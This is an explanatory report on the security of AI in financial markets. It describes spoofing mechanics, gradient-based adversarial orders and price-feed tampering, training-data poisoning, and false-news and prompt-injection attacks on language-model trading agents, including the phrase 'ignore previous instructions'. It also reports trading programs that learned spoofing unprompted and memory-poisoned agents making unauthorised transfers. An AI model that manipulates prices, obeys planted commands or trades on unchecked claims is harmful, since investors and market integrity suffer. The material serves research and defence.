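# Security of AI in Financial Markets: Attack, Misuse, IT Weaknesses and the Research Still Needed

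## How AI is used in financial markets, and what can go wrong

Financial markets are where investors buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and contracts derived from them, now almost entirely by computer. Artificial intelligence (AI) here means software that works from patterns in data rather than only from rules written by a programmer. Banks, funds and private investors use it to read news, forecast prices and place orders, and the firms that keep trade records use it to catch errors. The security of these systems is a young and broad field of study. It covers people who trick or take over trading programs, people who use such programs to cheat others, and the damage that programs can do to a market without anyone intending it.

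### The life of a trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of a manufacturer. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, divides such a trade into pre-trade, execution and post-trade stages, and AI is used in each.

The fund's manager begins with research. Data vendors sell prices, company filings and news, and increasingly also satellite pictures, weather records and measures of mood on social media. AFM cites a 2024 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 43% of investment managers used AI to bring such unconventional data into their models. Language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) process some of the text. For example, Bloomberg, the best known vendor, offers AI summaries of the calls in which companies discuss their results. The manager then uses this research to decide what to buy and how much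 to pay.

The fund then sends its order to a broker, a firm that trades on the exchange on behalf of clients. Buying 200,000 shares at once would drive up the price before the fund had finished, so the broker uses a program to split the order into small pieces and choose when to send each one. Most shares trade on several exchanges, so the program also chooses where to send each piece. The seller is often a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day and earns the difference between its two prices. Market makers use their own models to forecast the next small price movement, to avoid selling too cheaply to someone who knows more than they do.

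When a buying and a selling order match, the two sides have a contract, but no shares or money have moved yet. A clearing house becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller, and takes collateral from both so that the collapse of one does not ruin the other. Settlement usually follows a day or two later, when a central securities depository, which keeps the register of who owns what, moves the shares to the buyer's account in exchange for payment. Settlement can fail if the two sides' records disagree. Penalties for failed settlement on Target2-Securities, the EU's shared settlement platform, averaged more than €52 million a month in 2024, according to AFM. Some depositories now use AI tools to flag doubtful trades early. Firms can also use language models to help write the reports that supervisors use to reconstruct what happened in the market. Errors in these reports are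 easy to miss because they don't move prices.

### The order book

Most exchanges match orders by means of an order book, the list of resting buy and sell orders for a security, ranked by price. A very small one might look like this:

| Side | Price (€) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.05 | 600 |
| Sell | 10.03 | 300 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 500 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 400 |

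Nobody trades yet, because the best buyer offers €10.00 and the best seller asks €10.02. The two-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint, €10.01, serves as the current price. Now the pension fund's broker sends an order to buy 400 shares immediately. The order takes the 200 shares at €10.02 and another 200 at €10.03, at an average price of €10.025. The cheapest remaining offer is 100 shares at €10.03, so the midpoint rises to €10.015. This price change caused by one's own order is called market impact. The rise is only half a cent, but the fund still has 199,600 shares to buy.

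The same order book shows how a trader can deceive others with orders alone. In the original table, the 300 shares offered at €10.03 might belong to a trader who wants to sell them. She could sell immediately at €10.00, but instead she adds an order to buy 5,000 shares at €9.99, which she does not want filled. This raises buy orders from 1,200 of the 2,300 shares in the book (52%) to 6,200 of 7,300 (85%). A program that treats a surplus of buy orders as a sign of rising prices will quickly buy the 200 shares at €10.02 and then her 300 at €10.03. She then cancels the large order, having earned €9 more than she would have by selling at €10.00. A computer can repeat this all day, so the small gains add up.

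This is spoofing, usually defined as placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. It is a form of market abuse, the legal category that covers price manipulation and trading on inside information, meaning non-public facts that would move the price if they became public. Traders constantly and lawfully cancel orders, so whether a cancelled order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intention. That test does not fit well when a program has only learned that large cancelled orders are profitable.

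### Four kinds of automation

The term "AI trading" covers at least four kinds of program that send orders or help to send them.

A fixed-rule algorithm follows rules its programmer wrote. It may sell a fiftieth of an order every ten minutes, or buy on one exchange whenever the price there is lower than on another by more than the cost of the trade. It does not learn, and it is not AI by the definition given above, though it can be very fast and go badly wrong.

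A predictive model uses past data to estimate something, such as the chance that the midpoint will be higher in ten seconds. The programmer chooses the data and the method, and training sets the numbers inside the model. The model produces a forecast, which another rule or a person has to turn into an order.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that earn the most reward, removes that further step. The designer specifies the reward, such as a low average purchase price, and the program finds behaviour that achieves it. A trading program trained this way may therefore learn to manipulate the market even though no one instructed it to.

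A trading agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that gathers information and proposes or places trades with some independence. Given a goal in ordinary words, it can search the web, query a vendor's database, write and run a calculation, keep notes, and use the broker's ordering system if its owner has connected it. It is the most flexible of the four, but it receives both instructions and information as text, so an attacker can hide commands in a page it reads (prompt injection).

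The four also differ in their output. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discusses "deep trading agents" built on neural networks. It is a speech by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system. According to the news site FIN's summary of the speech, the output of such a network can be either information or an action, such as an order ready to trade. This distinction is separate from how capable the program is. Fixed-rule algorithms have sent orders for decades without a person approving each one, whereas the owner of a far more capable language-model agent may only let it write memos. When regulators report that autonomous AI trading is rare, they mean trading by agents, not that humans approve most trades.

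### How far each is in use

Fixed-rule algorithms are standard in trading, and predictive models are nearly as common. AFM concluded as early as 2023 that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. Much less is known about how widely reinforcement learning is used. AFM describes self-learning models that split large orders and set market makers' prices, but does not estimate their share of trading. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms reported wider use of generative and agentic AI than of reinforcement learning or older statistical techniques. But the survey covers the whole financial industry, where four of the five most common uses are back-office work, so it does not establish how widely trading desks use these techniques.

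Better figures are available on AI agents. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for these 105 firms. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of them and acted within predefined rules at 46%. At 22%, agents needed human approval only for certain actions, which the regulators call conditional autonomy. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a firm can appear at several levels. No more than 9% used agents, or expected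 to in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments.

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The survey also relies on firms' descriptions of themselves and counts firms rather than orders or money, so a giant market maker counts as much as a small insurer. These are serious limits when estimating how much trading agents do, but the general direction is hard to doubt because other evidence agrees with it. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Financial Times story, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Presumably this too refers to agents, since predictive models are so common. AFM judged in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and typically remained subject to approvals designed by humans. The Financial Policy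 Committee took a similar view in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It considers the use of agents to be limited so far in systemically important functions, those whose failure would hurt the financial system at large. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) reports that human traders agree, though they have a stake in the question.

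The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in Britain. The difference probably comes from how "autonomy" is defined. If it includes agents that may act within set rules, the British figures are closer. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise caution about all claims of adoption because the industry has no clear definition of an agent.

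Exposure to AI can be extensive even where its autonomy is limited. An agent that only advises can pass false information to a person, who then trades on it. Surveys of regulated firms also leave out private investors, who, as AFM observes, increasingly ask general-purpose chatbots what to buy, outside the rules for investment advice. The limits on autonomy may not last long either. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June 2026 that having a human in the loop for every action of an agent was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

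An agent that would trade entirely on its own account cannot simply connect itself to the market, because access runs through brokers and the exchanges' own controls. AFM worries that growing autonomy could create an incentive to build unauthorised routes around them, but presents this as hypothetical.

### Four ways for things to go wrong

The dangers sort themselves by the part that AI plays in them.

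An attacker may deceive or hijack a trading program, making its owner the victim. The attacker can feed the program false orders or false news, corrupt the data it learns from, or plant instructions for it to follow. AFM cites research on cryptocurrency trading agents in which malicious text stored in an agent's long-term memory kept influencing its actions and could lead it to transfer funds without authorization.

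A person may use AI to abuse other investors, with the AI doing what its user wants. According to a summary by the legal-news site Mondaq, the FCA's *emerging technology horizon scan 2026* (2026) raises the possibility of a "swarm" of agents that create a false picture of a company by appearing to agree with one another. Pump-and-dump fraud, in which people talk up a share and then sell it to those they have persuaded, would then require far fewer people.

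AI may harm the market even without an attacker. Programs may learn to manipulate prices or to avoid competing with each other, or many of them may sell at the same moment because they respond to the same signal. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee is concerned that harm could follow even where each system works as its owner intended. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall, a member of that committee, warned in November that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

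Attackers may also use AI to find unknown flaws in the software of a bank, an exchange or a clearing house and break in through them. This can happen even if no AI is used for trading. Firms in the British survey named increased cyber risk as the most significant danger to the financial system from widespread use of AI.

The borders between these categories are not always obvious. The FCA's horizon scan, again in Mondaq's summary, also mentions agents that might carry out insider trading or spoofing without human involvement in the execution. How to classify such a case depends on what the person behind the agent intended, which this description leaves open. If someone told the agent to spoof, or set it up in the hope that it would, this is abuse by means of AI. If the agent started spoofing on its own while its owner only wanted good prices, it is harm with no attacker, even if the orders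 look similar in the exchange's records.

A false post that an AI trader takes for fact could belong to any of the four cases, which makes it harder to classify but a very useful test of them. In April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to AFM, the S&P 500 index of large American companies swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the rumour. AFM presents the episode as an example of trading models reacting in step. However, it does not separate purchases by programs from purchases by people who had seen the claim, so the episode is weaker evidence about AI than about rumours.

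If someone writes such a post to make trading programs buy, they are attacking the AI by deceiving it. If they have a language model write the rumour and run a hundred accounts to repeat it to human investors, they are misusing AI. If the post is an honest mistake or a bad joke, there is no attacker, and whatever the programs add to the price swing is harm they cause on their own. If someone uses AI to break into a news agency's feed and publish the claim there, the event begins as an attack on IT. The classification depends on whether anyone meant to mislead and whether AI was the target or the tool, not on the post's content or the price movement. AI can be both, when one program writes the lie and another trades on it. Such an event belongs under two headings because stopping it requires both a defence against the people spreading the rumour and one in the program that bought without checking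 the source.

### Threat models and security goals

A claim that an attacker could deceive a trading program means little unless readers know what abilities the attacker is assumed to have. Security researchers therefore write down a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have.

In a deliberate version of the tariff post, the attacker buys beforehand and then posts a rumour to make the index rise for a few minutes. He knows that some trading systems take in posts from X, but not which ones or how much weight they give them. He can change public text but nothing inside any firm. The account costs him almost nothing. His main expense is the money tied up in his position, and he also risks investigators asking who bought just before the rumour. The spoofer knows the order book exactly because the exchange publishes it, but she can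 change it only by adding or cancelling her own orders. Her risk is that a large seller turns up. There are 800 shares ahead of her false order in the queue, and if somebody sells through all of them and then through hers, she owes €49,950 for 5,000 shares she never wanted.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, sorts seventeen types of attack by when they occur: while a model is being trained or updated, while it makes decisions, or afterwards in the workflow around it. The survey stresses constraints that general research on deceiving AI tends to leave out. These constraints separate attacks that work in a laboratory from attacks that would make money. For instance, an attacker who falsifies a company's accounts has to make them still add up, and one who wants to mislead a bank's private model usually cannot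 look inside it. The second constraint is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try the same inputs on the real one. The survey also points out that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, not under real financial conditions.

Attacks differ in what they damage as well as in what the attacker can do. Computer security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information; the pension fund loses it if a rival learns of its order for 200,000 shares before the broker has bought them. Integrity means that data and programs are correct and nobody has altered them without permission. Availability means that a system works when people need it, which for a clearing house is all day.

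These definitions do not quite fit markets. A self-learning program may infer the fund's large order from a steady series of small purchases and buy ahead of it without having read anything secret. The tariff post arrived exactly as its author wrote it, so its integrity in the narrow sense was intact, but any program that bought on it still made a wrong decision. Zeng and colleagues use the wider term "decision integrity", which is usually more useful for attacks on trading models because attackers in finance often need no break-in and work through channels open to any customer.

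## Misleading trading models with orders, prices and corrupted training data

In a market, other people supply many of the numbers that a forecasting model uses. An adversarial input is data that someone has slightly altered to make a trained model give the wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which make an image classifier name the wrong object. The same method works on order books and price series, though an attacker has much less freedom there.

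### How a small change misleads a model

The simplest recipe comes from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, for instance a list of order sizes, and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient ∇L gives, for each number in the list, how fast the loss would grow as that number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) is the size of the change. Every number therefore moves by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. An attacker who wants a particular answer, such as "the price will rise", computes the loss against that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

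Tiny changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect because they add up. Zeng and colleagues recount the original explanation that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes. In a model with 6,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every input by 0.02 moves the output by 1.2 if all the shifts push it the same way. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.015. A model can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under a deliberately computed change of the same size.

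Suppose a simple trading model buys when the order-book imbalance, (B − A)/(B + A), exceeds 0.15, where B is the number of shares in buy orders (bids) and A is the number in sell orders (asks). With 1,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0 and the model does nothing. An attacker then adds bids for 500 shares, which raises the imbalance to 500/2,500 = 0.2, and cancels them after the model buys.

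Attacking a market model is difficult mostly because the attacker can't make all the changes that the gradient points towards. In this example, it points towards more bids and fewer asks, and adding 151 shares to the bids and removing 151 from the asks would have been enough (302/2,000 = 0.151). But she can't delete other people's asks. She can only buy them, which costs money and moves the price. If she only adds bids, she needs 353 shares.

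### Why markets are harder to attack than images

Unlike an altered photograph, a false order exposes the attacker to an unwanted trade, because it is a real order until she cancels it. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) points out that a large false order at the best price is extremely risky for its sender, because a program waiting to trade a large amount at a discount may take it. An order a few cents further away is safer but has less effect on the price.

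Because the exchange sends the same order book to everyone, the false bids reach the victim, other firms' programs and the exchange's surveillance at about the same time. Some other traders may sell to the misled program before the attacker does. The attacker also does not know how the victim's model works or what the order book will look like in ten seconds, so she has to prepare false bids that will work on models and in market conditions she has not seen.

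Prices also respond to trades. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025), which develops an order-book simulator, mentions the "square-root law" of market impact, under which a trade four times as large moves the price roughly twice as far. If enough programs buy because of false bids, the price rises and the forecast that the attacker induced comes true, whereas an image classifier tricked into labelling a cat as a dog remains wrong.

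### Attacks with orders

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to work with some of these limits. It used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from the autumn of 2019 and reduced each snapshot to the average of the ten best buy and ten best sell prices, weighted by order size. The models read one minute of data, or 6,000 of these averages, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The attacker could add whole shares at existing price levels, using at most $100,000 of capital, but could not alter prices directly.

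For one type of model, a plain neural network with four hidden layers, the random orders had a budget of more than $2 million.

| Stock | Normal accuracy | With random orders | With computed orders | Average capital for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so these models were barely better than chance to begin with. But an accuracy of 7% is far worse than chance, and noise alone does not produce that, so the computed orders were steering the model. The attack was less effective for Nvidia because its shares cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and traded much less. Orders in whole shares were therefore too coarse for the fine adjustments the attack needed.

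This first attack assumed that the attacker knew the model, the right answer and the whole minute of data in advance, which Goldblum and colleagues themselves call entirely unrealistic. They therefore computed fixed sequences of orders from past data and replayed them on later days. One sequence, prepared on the plain network for Ford, added about 0.8% to the size on the order book. It switched 36% of that network's correct predictions to the answer the attacker wanted, not counting cases where that answer was already correct. It also switched 40% of the correct predictions of a recurrent network, a different design not used to prepare the attack, but only 12% of those of a simple linear model. Researchers use the term "transfer" when an attack prepared on one model also works on another.

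Some of the computed orders clustered at the edges of the order book, much as a human spoofer's do. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing as a naive, hand-made adversarial input. The comparison is apt, except that the attacker here uses a gradient to choose orders instead of a spoofer's experience. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) cites a simulation in which a trading program told only to maximise profit also discovered spoofing.

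The experiment's main weakness is that other traders could not react to the false orders, which were inserted into a recording of trading from 2019. Real traders might have cancelled their own orders, copied the false ones or sold into them. The simulator also treated a false order as filled once any trade occurred at its price, and on that assumption the average attack cost less than a dollar. Better simulators would help, but *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* observes that even improved versions of its predecessor kept strong simplifying assumptions about how price levels depend on one another. Researchers are still working out how to test such simulators for market impact, which is the subject of *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

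### Attacks through the price feed

An attacker who controls the data a trading program receives can mislead it without placing any orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has broken into the broker's systems or the connection between the broker and its client, or who is the broker. The attacker changes the prices on their way to the trading program without affecting the market.

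Their three neural networks read 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the next five. For each stock and network, they computed one fixed pattern of changes to the prices, using 120 samples from three days in January 2018. The changes averaged 0.02% of the price, a few cents on a share worth $141. When they added the pattern to data from the following six weeks, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although the price had risen in only half of the samples. Random changes of the same size changed that figure by at most two percentage points. The pattern became less effective over the six weeks and was least effective in early February, when the market fell steeply.

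Patterns computed on one network worked on the others in 93% to 95% of cases for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues say the likely reason is that all three networks shared the code that prepared their data. The result is therefore limited evidence about firms with separately built systems, but it is a concern for private traders who download the same open-source program.

These networks may not closely resemble real trading models. They forecast the direction correctly about two times in three, whereas Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models usually beat a simple baseline by only a few percentage points. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) identifies another problem, which applies to forecasting attacks in general. A program that reads 25-minute windows uses the price from 10:05 in 25 successive forecasts. Earlier attacks altered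 each window separately, so they might require the 10:05 price to have 25 different false values. The paper requires a single change for each moment, shared by every window that contains it. The pattern of Nehemya and colleagues seems to break this rule, unless the victim downloads its whole history again every minute. They tested the pattern on randomly selected windows, so the conflict did not appear in their results.

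*Targeted Manipulation* (2025) points out that false prices are also easier to notice than altered pixels in an image. It presents attacks that target the slope of a stock forecast, which is more useful to a thief than just making the forecast inaccurate. It describes research on financial series as still at an early stage.

Some defences against a corrupted feed are ordinary security measures. The victim can buy prices from several brokers and compare them, though this costs money and honest feeds also differ slightly. Cryptography can prove where data came from, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) stress in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it can't prove the data are correct. It would stop an intruder who alters the feed in transit, but not a dishonest broker or a spoofer, because a spoofer's false orders are authentic entries in the order book.

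The other approach is to harden the model. Nehemya and colleagues retrained their model on data in which 40% of the examples contained the attack. The attack's success fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to a little under 60%, which removed most of the model's advantage over random guessing. This was even with a defender who knew the exact attack pattern in advance. Later results are somewhat better. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), which studies models that read tables of financial data, found that its defences reduced much of the damage but didn't eliminate it. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) trained a simulated market maker against an opponent that controls the market environment. Their simulation includes clustered orders and prices that respond to trades,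 which earlier work of this kind mostly left out. The training improved the market maker's worst outcomes in most of the complex settings. However, the opponent represents bad conditions in general, so the result doesn't show how the market maker would perform against a trader with a limited budget and a deliberate strategy.

### Corrupted training data

The attacks described so far target a finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, which causes errors later on inputs that nobody has tampered with. The taxonomy of Zeng and colleagues separates these two kinds of attack by stage. Four of its seventeen subtypes cover attacks on the numbers a finished model reads: changes to a few chosen inputs (S7), the one-step formula (S8), repeated optimisation (S9) and transfer from a substitute model (S10). Goldblum and colleagues used repeated optimisation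 and transfer. This division is based on the attacker's mathematics, but the access an attacker needs matters more for judging how likely an attack is. The division can group a spoofer, who needs only a trading account, with a feed hijacker, who has to break into a system.

In the three subtypes of data poisoning, the attacker changes the labels (S1), the features (S2) or whole training instances (S3). A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, and features are the numbers the model learns from. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Gallagher and colleagues (2022) on models that forecast share and futures prices. The attackers ran a simulated trade on every training example, picked the 10% that had earned least and swapped their "buy" and "sell" labels. The retrained model's losses rose by more than 130%. In a study of insurance claims, even flipping 5% of the labels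 at random cut the share of frauds that a model caught from 88% to 47%.

At a trading firm, a program creates these labels by checking whether the price rose in the next ten seconds. To flip a label, an attacker needs access to the firm's or its data vendor's database, or has to move the real price at the right moments, which costs money each time.

Features are more exposed because detailed order-book records include orders that were later cancelled, so models train on past spoofing whether or not the spoofer intended it. A 2016 attack by Alfeld and colleagues on natural-gas price forecasts is closer to an adversarial input than to poisoning, although Zeng and colleagues also class it as poisoning, because the model was fixed and the attacker altered the recent prices it started from. The forecasting method feeds each prediction into the next, so a small early change grows. Changes within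 a total budget of 10% produced pronounced spikes or dips at dates the attacker chose.

An attacker who adds whole instances to the training data can teach a model a false rule. For example, a trader could repeatedly place an unusual pattern of bids and then actually buy, until models trained on the record associate the pattern with rising prices. She could then place the same bids and sell. She would not need to break into any system, but each repetition would cost her money, and she would not know whether any model had learned the rule. None of the poisoning experiments that Zeng and colleagues describe tested anything like this with real orders.

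Firms retrain their models often because markets change, and the retraining method determines how long corrupted data do damage. If a firm builds a new model every night from the last 60 trading days, one corrupted day will be used in 60 successive models and then drop out. If the firm instead updates yesterday's model with today's data, the corrupted day can continue to influence the model after its data are no longer used, with no fixed end date. If the model's own trades also affect the prices it learns from next, its errors can lead to further errors.

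*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists stock-prediction models among those that learn in real time. It considers continually updated models more resistant to ordinary poisoning but possibly vulnerable to a slow kind that adds a little false data at each update. Zeng and colleagues report a test of this slow poisoning by Zhan and colleagues (2024), in which the error rate was 0% after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% after the fifteenth. A firm that watched only overall accuracy would have noticed almost nothing for ten rounds. The data were artificial points in two dimensions, so the figures can't be applied to real trading models, but the late jump in errors shows the risk of judging a model by its last few updates.

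Some reinforcement-learning programs have another weakness because they plan using a learned model of how their environment responds. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) notes that even subtle errors in such a model can grow into large ones over a long plan. A program with a slightly wrong estimate of market impact might split a large order badly all day.

According to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), standard defences discard training examples that reduce accuracy, discard outliers, or use a small trusted set of data as a guide. All three are hard to apply in finance. Market crashes are outliers, so discarding outliers removes the most important days to train on, and trusted data go out of date. The remaining three training-stage subtypes (S4 to S6) concern models that several institutions train together without sharing their data,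 as banks may do to detect fraud. They presumably matter less to trading firms, which have little reason to train models with their competitors.

### Would such attacks make money?

Even if all these experiments are sound, there are reasons to doubt that an attacker would profit. Markets are noisy, the victim's model is secret, and false orders are expensive when somebody fills them.

Noise is the weakest of these objections. In both early studies, the models coped well with random changes but failed under computed changes of the same size or smaller. Noise does help the victim in another way, since a false forecast may not lead to a trade. The firm's other rules may block the trade, or the firm may have used up its budget. Neither study measured what an attacker would have earned from the victim's trades.

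Secrecy is a better defence than the transfer results suggest. In each study, the substitute and the target came from the same laboratory, were trained on the same kind of data and used the same features. An attacker outside a firm would have to guess the target's data and features. She might instead build an imitation of the target by watching how it trades. Zeng and colleagues describe work by Piazza and colleagues in which attacks prepared on such imitations also harmed the target, a program trading bitcoin in a simulation. But on most exchanges the public record doesn't show which firm sent which order, so it would be hard to collect enough examples of the target's trades.

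The most serious objection is that spoofing can lose money. The spoofer in the first order book above gained €9. If someone had filled her false order for 5,000 shares and she had then sold the shares for two cents less each, she would have lost €100, the profit from about eleven successful attempts. Whether spoofing is profitable depends on how often false orders are filled.

Fabre and Challet tried to calculate this from live data. They trained a small neural network on a million Coinbase orders to predict how the midpoint would move in the next second, based on the size of each new order and its distance from the best price. They then compared the expected cost of a small genuine sale with and without a large false bid, counting fees and the loss if the bid was filled. Of 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500 over four days in December 2024, 31% would have made spoofing profitable on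 average. These orders were further from the best price than other large orders, and none was at the best price. The network also predicted that bitcoin orders would move the price of ether, another cryptocurrency, so the false order and the genuine one need not be in the same market.

This doesn't mean that 31% of large orders were spoofing, because Fabre and Challet had no account identifiers and could not see traders' intentions. Their genuine order was worth only $100, so a price improvement of a tenth of a per cent would earn ten cents. More importantly, the network learned what usually follows a large bid, and people often place large bids because they have reason to expect a rise. It can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the sender's knowledge, and a false order isn't based on such knowledge. The paper also dates its training data to 2022, so either one of the years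 is a misprint or the network was two years old when they used it.

The cost objection therefore doesn't rule out crude attacks. Goldblum and colleagues describe human spoofing as effective enough that the United States banned it in 2010. It is still unknown whether a computed attack earns more than a hand-made one, or is harder to detect, once other traders respond. None of these studies tested a computed attack against a firm's working model or recorded a profit after fills, fees and price changes. Researchers can't test one in a live market, because placing the orders would itself be spoofing. Exchange records show who cancelled which orders but not why a program bought, and only the victim's own logs could show that a false order changed its forecast. Even the victim may not look, because a loss of a cent or two per share is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad prediction.

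## False information aimed at AI traders

A trading agent reads news as well as prices, and almost anyone can publish something that looks like news. In a false-information attack, someone plants untrue content that an AI trader takes as fact and trades on. The attacker does not change the agent's code, training or instructions and, unlike in prompt injection, does not need hidden commands. If the owner has told the agent to sell on serious bad news, and it reads a false report that police have arrested a company's chief executive, the agent is working correctly when it sells.

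### Fooling programs and fooling people

People spread lies that move prices long before generative AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). The hackers needed a trusted account to be believed, but generative AI offers other ways to make a lie convincing, such as photographs of events that never happened, cloned voices of executives, and hundreds of posts worded differently enough to seem written by hundreds of people.

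A fake meant for a trading program has to reach the feed that the program reads, in a form it can process, but it doesn't have to spread widely or look good. A dull sentence that nobody would share may be enough to fool an agent that reads only text, which a convincing photograph would not affect. A person who reads a false report of an arrest may also doubt it, ask a colleague or be away from the desk, which gives the company time to deny the story.

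Private investors are probably the most exposed. Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood, an American retail broker, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. Few of these customers will have the approval procedures common at regulated firms.

### What a single post can do

In an experiment published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena assumed an attacker who could only post in public places such as X or an investor forum. The attacker couldn't see the trading agent's instructions, didn't know which model it used and had no money to trade with. The agent was a short program that sent GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, some news and a day's prices and indicators for one share, and prompted it for a trading order. The agent's instructions were to follow trends.

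For each of 15 American shares, the researchers recorded the agent's decision based on ordinary news. They then added a false news item and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. Chance doesn't explain the changes, because the agent repeated its ordinary decision in all 150 control runs.

False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 runs. Commands to the agent, in the style of "ignore previous instructions", changed it in only 14% of 3,000 runs, or 16% when excluding commands meant to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Two short false items changed the decision on all 15 shares in every repetition. One reported the arrest of the chief executive, and the other reported the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. Vague claims that the mood had turned against a share worked about half the time.

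When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest report but kept the claim the same, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They tested each report on a single share with five repetitions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They also cite a study of AI forecasters in which the claimed publisher made no difference, so other systems may not be as sensitive to wording.

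The attacks' success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A false panel of technical indicators changed the decision 91% of the time when the agent was going to do nothing, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy, because the genuine indicators already supported buying. False good news worked more often than false bad news in every matched pair. A false report of strong earnings worked 71% of the time and one of weak earnings 22%, since an agent that owns no shares often has no reason to react to bad news. Telling the agent to trade conservatively instead of aggressively cut the attacks' average success rate across five stocks from 70% to 28%.

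The attack worked every time on the three shares tested, even when the false item was mixed with as many as 240 other headlines. However, the other headlines were general economic news repeated from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the false claim.

Better models were somewhat less vulnerable. On five of the strongest attacks, the average success rate fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with the larger GPT-4o. The larger model detected false indicators and false agreement among sources, which conflicted with its other data, but it still acted on the invented arrest or resignation in 93% of cases. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o overall, at 45%. Four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46% to 72% of trials when the false item looked like an ordinary headline. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had ignored the same items when they appeared in a block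 marked as adversarial, so a test with marked items would have given it a perfect score.

None of these models was among the most capable on sale by late 2026, and a newer model might do better. Wang and Saxena reply that private traders run cheap, fast models because news loses its value within minutes. A more basic limit is that Wang and Saxena put every false item directly into the agent's news, so they did not measure how often a post from an unknown account would get through.

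The researchers also replayed two months of real prices for six shares to measure the attack's effect on the victim's money. The agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. A single false news item made almost no difference. Repeated false good news made the agent trade about $16,000 at a time in the direction the attacker wanted, but left the victim $1,309 better off on average, mostly because of one share, the chipmaker Micron. Repeated false bad news cost the victim $309 on average. The replay ignored any effect of the agent's orders on prices, so it did not test whether an attacker could profit by using those orders to move prices.

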